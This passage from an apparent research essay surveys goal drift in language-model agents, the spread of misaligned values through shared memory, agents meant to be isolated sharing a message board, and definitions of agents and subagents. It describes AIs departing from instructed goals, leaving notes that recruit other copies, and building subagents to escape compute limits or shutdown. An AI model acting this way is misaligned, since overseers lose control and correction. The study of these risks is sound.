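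The argument relies on the fact that an agent has to interpret a goal before acting on it. Suppose that training has given an agent the aim of being helpful and harmless to people. If it later concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and stores this conclusion, it will apply the aim to them too from then on. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from. Most of what an agent learns will only help it pursue its goals more effectively, but Herd expects it to be hard in practice to separate that learning from learning that changes the goals.

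Herd also expects that an agent may make its values more consistent over time by reflecting on its stored conclusions. This could be good or bad, depending on which values prevail. A subagent that began as a loose collection of tendencies might end up with one stable goal because it could remember its earlier conclusions and reflect on them.

In 2025 this was mostly a prediction. Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, and described the early evidence as noisy. There were reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and of long conversations between language models that ended in radical statements. Herd hadn't reproduced them. A chatbot that repeats from its notes that it wants to survive may not have that aim, so a better test would be whether the notes change its choices in situations they don't mention.

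Researchers have measured a simpler effect, called goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage the investments of a fictional firm. The instructions at the top of the context window were either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions, and each goal required different stocks. The model then received news articles and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other goal but contained no order to switch. The researchers compared the share of available money the model put into stocks that suited its assigned goal with and without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a drift score of 0.2. They repeated each test with 20 random seeds.

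All four models drifted. When the prompt only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other reduced drift in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

The goal stayed in the context window throughout these tests, so losing it can't explain the models' drift. Arike and colleagues found that drift went together with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context as it got longer. As the model's past actions took up more of the window, its next action resembled them more and depended less on the instructions. Memory of past inputs can therefore weaken a goal as well as preserve it. The agent in the corridor can't drift because it has no history to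 imitate.

Newer models drift much less under this pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same simulation with models released up to 2025, using an even more explicit prompt, ten random seeds and a score that returns to zero if the model corrects its portfolio. With profit as the goal, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

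The result changed when the newer models received a record of another model's drift. GPT-4o-mini first managed the portfolio for 30 steps and strayed from the goal. Another model then received the whole record as if it were its own and continued for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both reliable before, drifted further. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but often failed to follow it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

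This resembles what happened to π′ when we replaced its record with another agent's moves. It doesn't show that language models perform anything like Alexander's calculation. All the takeovers also started from one run by GPT-4o-mini, so a different record might have had a different effect.

Some of the apparent drift may also come from misunderstanding the task. In a related test, GPT-4o-mini started with a temporary goal of low emissions and was then supposed to switch to profit. The models that took over from it often put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt included an instruction to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. When they removed that instruction from the original takeover test, GPT-5-mini did noticeably worse, which suggests that the task was unclear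 without it.

Another experiment comes closer to showing a goal that persists only in the record. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the original instructions to ask for low emissions and let the model continue for ten more steps. This removed the instruction to pursue profit but left the record of the model acting on it. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit.

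In those two models, the earlier goal outlasted the instruction that had created it. Their parameters hadn't changed, so the difference must have come from the context. The cause could be the record of past purchases, but it could also be the emails in the last ten steps, which also encouraged profit-seeking. The models may also have been continuing a habit rather than pursuing an outcome. To test this, researchers could change the market so that the stocks the model had been buying stopped being profitable. A model that was still pursuing profit would buy different ones.

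Menon and colleagues also tested whether drift comes from a general failure to put the system's instructions above a user's. When the two conflicted directly, Qwen3-235B followed the system's instructions more often than any other model outside the GPT family, yet it was among the models most prone to drift. In a second simulation, run with only five seeds, models ordered a queue of hospital patients. Most recovered after taking over a bad record, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers suspect that the simpler task made it easier to see what to do.

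In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the goals and the records. The tests therefore didn't cover the situation that concerns Herd, in which a model chooses what to write down for later use.

### Goals that spread through shared memory

A goal could spread between agents if one agent's record can change what another does. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in May 2025, describes how this might happen when many copies of a model share a long-term memory. In its example, a very small fraction of copies come to dislike how the developer treats AI systems. Most of them do nothing, but one leaves a note that makes later copies more inclined to care about the same issue. Some of those copies write similar notes.

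According to the post, this process would favour goals about influencing the distant future. A copy with such a goal has a reason to influence other copies, because copies that share the goal can help to achieve it, whereas a copy whose goal is to give the most polite possible answer to the present question has no such reason. Long-term goals could therefore become more common, even if training had made them rare. Tests before release might miss them, since they would spread only after many tasks and many changes to the memory.

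Whether a goal spreads or dies out depends on how often readers adopt it. Suppose each note reaches 20 later copies. If 10% of them adopt the goal and write their own note, the number of notes doubles each round, so one note leads to 1,024 in the tenth round. If only 3% do, each round has on average 0.6 times as many notes as the last, and the goal soon disappears. Nobody has measured this rate for goals that arise on their own. The takeovers reported by Menon and colleagues suggest that it would vary greatly between models, but those models inherited a long record of actions, and a short note might have less influence.

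Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and says there were no clear concrete examples of it. The post also gives a reason to expect few copies to adopt the unwanted goal at first. Most copies start without it, so they might report a suspicious note instead of acting on it, and the developer could use them to search the memory for such notes. This protection weakens once most copies that read a note are persuaded by it. The developer can also return the model to its original state, delete the memory from time to time, or split it into independent stores. All of these measures depend on copies having no other place to leave messages for one another.

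An agent that might seem from the outside to have no memory beyond its own task can still receive information from earlier work, as an incident in July 2026 shows. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared a message board. Each agent's inputs could include what other agents had written earlier, so the system that had memory of past inputs was larger than the one its developers had in mind.

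The shared board isn't evidence that a goal spread from agent to agent. Many of the agents had the same kind of task and wanted a passing score on it, so they could have had the same aim without reading any messages. They could have learned from the board how to pursue that aim without adopting a new one. Wijk and colleagues also didn't investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour, so it's unclear how much of it was already in the parameters. To test whether agents can pick up a goal from a shared record, researchers could show the same messages to agents with an unrelated task, later remove the messages, and check whether the agents keep pursuing the aim they read about.

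## What counts as an unaligned subagent

Whether an agent has adopted a goal from a shared record, or a chess network has the goal of winning, depends partly on what counts as having a goal. Researchers have defined agents in several ways, and the definitions differ on whether an agent needs memory. One requires an agent to have internal state, while another allows even a table of ready-made answers to count as an agent.

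### Anything with inputs, state and actions

Under the definition in the 2018 argument, anything with inputs, internal state and outputs is an agent, including plants and bacteria. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) also requires goal-directedness, but still counts all living things as agents.

anon1's definition covers too many things inside a network to be useful. Each of the 48 recurrent units in Wang and colleagues' bandit network receives inputs, carries numbers from one step to the next and sends out a signal, so each counts as an agent. Every group of units also counts, so this small network contains about 280 trillion agents by that definition. For most of them, we couldn't say whether the goal differs from the training objective.

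### Search by an explicit objective

Hubinger and colleagues define a learned optimizer as a trained system that searches among options according to an objective. The definition doesn't mention memory, but what counts as search is unclear. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* notes that an attention layer might technically qualify, because it scans many inputs and gives some of them more weight. The post considers it meaningless to ask whether transformers "truly" optimize, and focuses instead on whether they can plan far enough ahead to cause serious harm.

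*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* describes a continuum from brute-force search to lookup tables. Suppose a bakery sells 100 − p loaves a day at a price of p pence and wants to take in as much money as possible. It could find the best price in several ways:

- Calculate the takings at every price and keep the best.
- Pick a price, check whether a slightly higher one would bring in more, and use the answer to rule out half of the remaining prices. Repeat until one is left.
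- Use calculus, which shows that the best price is half the price at which nobody buys.
- Look up the answer in a table that lists the best price for each level of demand.

Trying every price is clearly a search, and it gives 50 pence. Calculus gives the same answer without comparing prices, but it still uses the objective and works for other levels of demand. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* proposes including the whole range of methods instead of deciding where search ends.

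### Weaker definitions based on behaviour

The post uses the term "mesa-controller" for any trained system that effectively steers towards an objective, whether it searches, reacts like a thermostat or relies on memorized tricks. The term is this broad because, according to the post, two systems that are equally good at steering the world are equally worrying, whatever happens inside them.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that this definition includes every highly competent policy. The post therefore adds that the system must not be totally myopic. A system that answers each question with no regard for anything later doesn't push the world in a consistent direction, even if its answers are bad. The post leaves open how to define "totally myopic".

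Myopia is different from lack of memory. A chatbot that remembers a whole conversation could still choose each reply without regard to its effect on later ones, and a chess network without memory can choose a move because it leads to checkmate two moves later.

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* also considers a narrower definition, under which a system must represent its objective explicitly. Without such a representation, a system may learn one harmful habit, but there is little reason to expect its other habits to favor the same outcome. Leela's preference for quiet moves could be an isolated habit of this kind. If the network represented the aim of keeping its pieces, we would expect that aim to affect its moves in many kinds of position.

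Another definition in the post depends only on whether the system competently pursues a different objective when circumstances change. The maze system that heads for red things meets this definition if it skilfully reaches a red chair in a maze with blue doors. If it just bumps into walls, it doesn't meet the definition, because it isn't pursuing a different objective.

### Changing what actions do

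*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left.

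| p | q | Chance of cheese after choosing right | After choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that knows about these changes goes right in the first row and left in the others. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

The method can also identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenters arrange things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a means. The mouse responds to changes in where the cheese is even though nothing further depends on eating it, which shows that getting the cheese matters in itself. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and goals under certain assumptions,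 including that agents always choose optimally and can respond to every change.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if the heater started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy with fixed parameters.

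Passing this test can require memory because a system, like the agents in ForkWorld, can adapt to a change in the effects of its actions only if it gets information about the change. Unless the present input includes a sign such as "controls reversed", the system has to remember what its earlier actions did, or someone has to retrain it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its concept of "functional agency" on the definition.

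Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a predictive test that only requires watching the system. An observer compares two explanations of its behaviour. In one, the system is a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs. In the other, it is an agent that usually picks the best action for some goal. If the observer starts out undecided, then

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

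where G and D are the probabilities that the agent and device explanations gave to the observed behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by more than 900 to one.

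The result also depends on which explanations the observer considers. In one run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. For this same path, the odds favored the device explanation by about a trillion to one if agents could never change goals, but favored the agent explanation by hundreds of trillions to one if they occasionally could.

Memory isn't necessary to pass this test. Orseau and colleagues note that the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, only reacts to its input, but "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of the network than a list of its parameters. Kenton and colleagues object that such a test is based only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

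### A table and a search program with identical outputs

The corridor agent that moves towards its charger shows how much these definitions differ. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays. We could build it as a table with 25 entries, one for each combination of its cell and the charger's. We could also write a program that works out where each move would lead, measures the distance from there to the charger and picks the move that ends closest.

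Both give the same output for every input, so they steer equally well and the behavioural definition includes both. Only the program searches, so only it is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Neither keeps anything from one input to the next, although the program briefly has to store the best move it has found so far, so anon1's definition excludes both.

The predictive test can't distinguish the table from the program either, because it uses only their behaviour. Suppose the observer sees all 25 responses, and had assumed that a device was equally likely to be any of the 3²⁵ possible tables. The probability that a device would produce these responses is then about one in 850 billion. If the observer had considered ten equally likely goals for an agent, including reaching the charger, the probability that an agent would produce them is one in ten. The observer therefore concludes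 that both the table and the program are agents. But "go right if the charger's number is higher" is also a short rule that a device could follow. If the observer had given a device a one in ten chance of following it, the agent and device explanations would be equally likely for both the table and the program.

Suppose someone swaps the wires so that "left" moves the agent right. The table doesn't adapt, and neither does the program if its description of the moves is fixed. Someone would have to change 20 entries to repair the table, but could repair the program by correcting that description. A program that could detect the change and correct its own description would pass Kenton and colleagues' test, but with the original wiring it could still behave exactly like the table.

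In practice, more tests can help distinguish the program from the table. If the corridor gets a sixth cell, the program still works, but the table has no entry for it. Even so, a long enough table could pass any finite set of tests. A table for all of chess would be impossibly large, so strong play in unfamiliar positions shows that a network has learned something more compact. That could be a set of good heuristics instead of a search. To tell which, researchers have to examine the network's internals, as they did when they overwrote parts of Leela's activations.

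### Being an optimizer and containing one

A network that contains a search process may not be an optimizer as a whole. In a comment on Hubinger and colleagues' posts, a reader considered a network that uses the same search machinery both to predict other people's choices and to make its own. The reader argued that such a network contains an optimizer and decides how to use it, which is different from being one. A coauthor replied that the network would have learned all of this, including how to use the machinery. The reader accepted that but thought the distinction still mattered.

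Search matters for unaligned subagents because a search can have an objective that the rest of the network doesn't share. For example, a taxi firm's route-finding software searches for the shortest route, but the firm may send drivers the long way round to earn more. An auditor who examined only the software would get the firm's goal wrong, and might not notice the software at all if they examined only the firm's accounts.

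### Drawing a boundary

To say that a network contains a subagent, we also have to decide which parts of the network belong to the subagent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) starts from a definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal. The paper argues that whether something is an agent depends on choices made by whoever describes it. For instance, someone describing a thermostat could include the heater within its boundary or leave it out.

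A subagent may have no obvious boundary within a network. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that optimization will be spread throughout the network and vary with the task, so that a language model would use different circuits to choose chess moves and Go moves. One reader instead expected some general problem-solving circuits that could serve many different motives, and so would not belong to any single subagent.

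Kenton and colleagues analyse actor-critic learning, where the number of agents depends on how the system is described. A critic estimates the reward for each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the critic's estimates for two actions are 3 and 5. The actor takes the second, the real reward is 4, and the critic lowers its estimate of 5. By the causal test, the actor and critic are two agents. The critic's goal is to estimate accurately and the actor's goal is a high estimate, so neither has the reward itself as its goal. But describing the system with fewer variables gives one agent that pursues the reward.

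Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. A third description, with the critic as the only agent, leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Their procedure can also wrongly merge agents. If a human and a robot have the same goal, it attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

### Subagents that an AI builds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, used "subagent" differently, to mean an agent that an AI deliberately creates to carry out its task. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), he argues that such agents would undermine many safety measures. For example, if developers limit how much computing power an AI may use, it could build a second AI with the same goal and no such limit, which could keep pursuing that goal even if the developers switched off the original.

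A rule against building subagents would have to define them, which Armstrong considers almost impossible. He asks whether the term includes a corporation, an employee, a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate, or an idea that spreads through the population. His best suggestion is that a subagent reacts and plans, so it would, for example, divert a meteor heading for Earth. But an AI bound by this definition could build subagents that don't react in the specified way.

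In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong considers measuring how a subagent processes information. In one example, an AI wants a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the rest. The AI will be asleep when someone announces the right door, so it programs a robot to get the paperclip. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that uses the announcement always succeeds. If a guard blocks the way, a robot with a powerful weapon needs little information to get past, but an unarmed robot has to persuade or trick the guard. Armstrong hoped to grade subagents by tasks like these, but thought the idea would probably fail without something more.

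The door example gives one reason to doubt that the measure detects goals. The robot that always succeeds may need to remember a number while it walks, but it doesn't need a goal, because "go to the door you hear" is a simple rule. The measure detects that the robot uses information, but a lookup table can also use information without having a goal.

Armstrong imagined an AI that intentionally evades a definition. Even without such intent, developers who repeatedly trained a network to avoid whatever their subagent detector flagged might end up with subagents that the detector misses.

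### Comparing a goal with the training objective

A subagent is unaligned if its goal differs from the training objective, but the two may not be directly comparable. The simulated Nadia's wish to catch a train differs from a measure of errors in labels. By that standard, though, almost every useful part of a network that has its own goal is unaligned. This includes the critic, which aims at accurate estimates, even though those estimates help the system earn reward.

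A more useful test would be whether the goals conflict. Let U(x, a) be how well output a serves the subagent's goal in situation x, and R(x, a) how well it scores on the training objective. The goals conflict if, in some situation the system might meet, the output that is best for U isn't best for R. The maze system's goals conflict when the door is blue and the chair is red. In Nadia's case, we can't write down U until we know how her choices inside the simulation affect the label. R can be missing too. If a classifier is trained on labelled photographs, its output for an unlabelled photograph has no score.

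A system's goal can remain unclear even when we have a full record of its behaviour, because we don't know what it believes. A man who walks to a closed bakery may want bread and think the shop is open, or he may just want a walk. Orseau and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their experiments by assuming that the triangle knew the grid and that its only possible goals were the four balloons.

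There may also be no single goal to find. In the discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' posts, one participant expected trained systems to have broad abilities without a cleanly separate objective. The participant argued that people are like this, since someone may want a family and later decide to devote their life to public service. Such a system could be either more or less dangerous than one with a fixed goal, but it would have no single formula that we could compare with the training objective.

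### Committees whose members can veto a change

A system with several subagents may also behave differently from any one of them. Wentworth illustrated this with a committee choosing a pizza, and the version in *Why Not Subagents?* uses these values:

| Pizza | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

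David and John trade their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Suppose they start with cheese and are offered mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni, in that order. They accept mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and they accept pepperoni. If anchovy is offered first, they accept it, and David then vetoes both mushroom and pepperoni, so the same three offers leave them with anchovy instead of pepperoni.

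Their choice depends on the past, but they can make it without remembering the past, by comparing the pizza on offer with the one they have. If they can see both, their policy is a memoryless function that a lookup table with 25 entries could store. The pizza they have serves the same purpose as the lamp in the corridor. If it were in another room, they would have to remember which pizza they accepted last, but nothing before that.

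Some path-dependent preferences require information about the past. Wentworth imagined someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Being in New York doesn't reveal the route, so this traveller needs a memory of it or a record such as an old train ticket. In a financial market, the distribution of wealth among the traders serves as this record, because it depends on earlier trades and affects later ones, even when prices return to where they were.

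Wentworth argued that any consistent preferences among finitely many options, meaning preferences that never go round in a circle, match those of some committee that decides unanimously. But this doesn't show that a committee produces the choices. The 25-entry table makes exactly the same choices as David and John, though it has no members. Readers also pointed out that an agent may lack a preference between two options because it has too little information or time to think. Wentworth conjectured in reply that evolution would favour real committees, because changing a committee's members keeps its preferences consistent, while changing some other mechanism usually wouldn't.

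Four years later, *Why Not Subagents?* retracted the claim that such a committee has no reason to change. David and John refuse to switch from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could agree in advance that each will sometimes give up a veto.

For example, suppose 100 evenings start with mushroom and 100 with anchovy, with at most one offer per evening. On 20 of the mushroom evenings someone offers anchovy, and on 40 of the anchovy evenings someone offers pepperoni. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his half the time, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, so in effect 20 mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni. David and John each gain 20 points in total.

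If both give up these vetoes completely, they rank the pizzas in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. The committee then acts like a single agent with a goal that neither member had. The agreement has to last, but it doesn't have to be stored in memory. The post suggests that evolution or gradient descent could set the preferences in advance, which would put the agreement in a network's fixed parameters.

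The argument is informal and assumes that David and John expect the same offers and agree on terms. They also have to think about the future when they make the agreement but not when they trade, although the post suggests a fix. A critic added that the members' gains don't show that a single agent with the same incomplete preferences would prefer to make such a commitment.

### Four systems compared

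The table below applies the four definitions to whole systems, with separate columns for the causal and predictive versions of the last one. A part of a system could get a different answer. A system with a "yes" is unaligned only if it also has a goal that conflicts with the training objective. Question marks show uncertain entries, mostly ones where nobody has run the relevant test.

The lookup table is the one for the corridor with the charger. The chess network is Leela's policy network, which looks ahead, though it is unclear whether it compares lines in a way that counts as search. It would probably keep playing as before if someone changed the rules without retraining it. The bandit learner adapts when a different arm starts to give the reward, if the change resembles those it met in training, but a short rule like "stay after a win" might explain much of its behaviour. A language-model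 agent could read in its notes that a command now does something else and stop using it. It is unclear whether the agent also searches by an explicit objective, because a written comparison of options doesn't show what determines the choice.

| System | Has inputs, state and actions | Searches by an explicit objective | Steers towards an outcome | Adapts to changed effects (causal) | Easier to predict as an agent (predictive) |
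|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | Yes | No | ? Depends on the observer |
| Single-pass chess network | No | ? | Yes? | No? | Yes? |
| Recurrent bandit learner | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes? For familiar changes | ? |
| Language-model agent with notes | Yes | ? | Yes? | Yes? If it learns of the change | Yes? |
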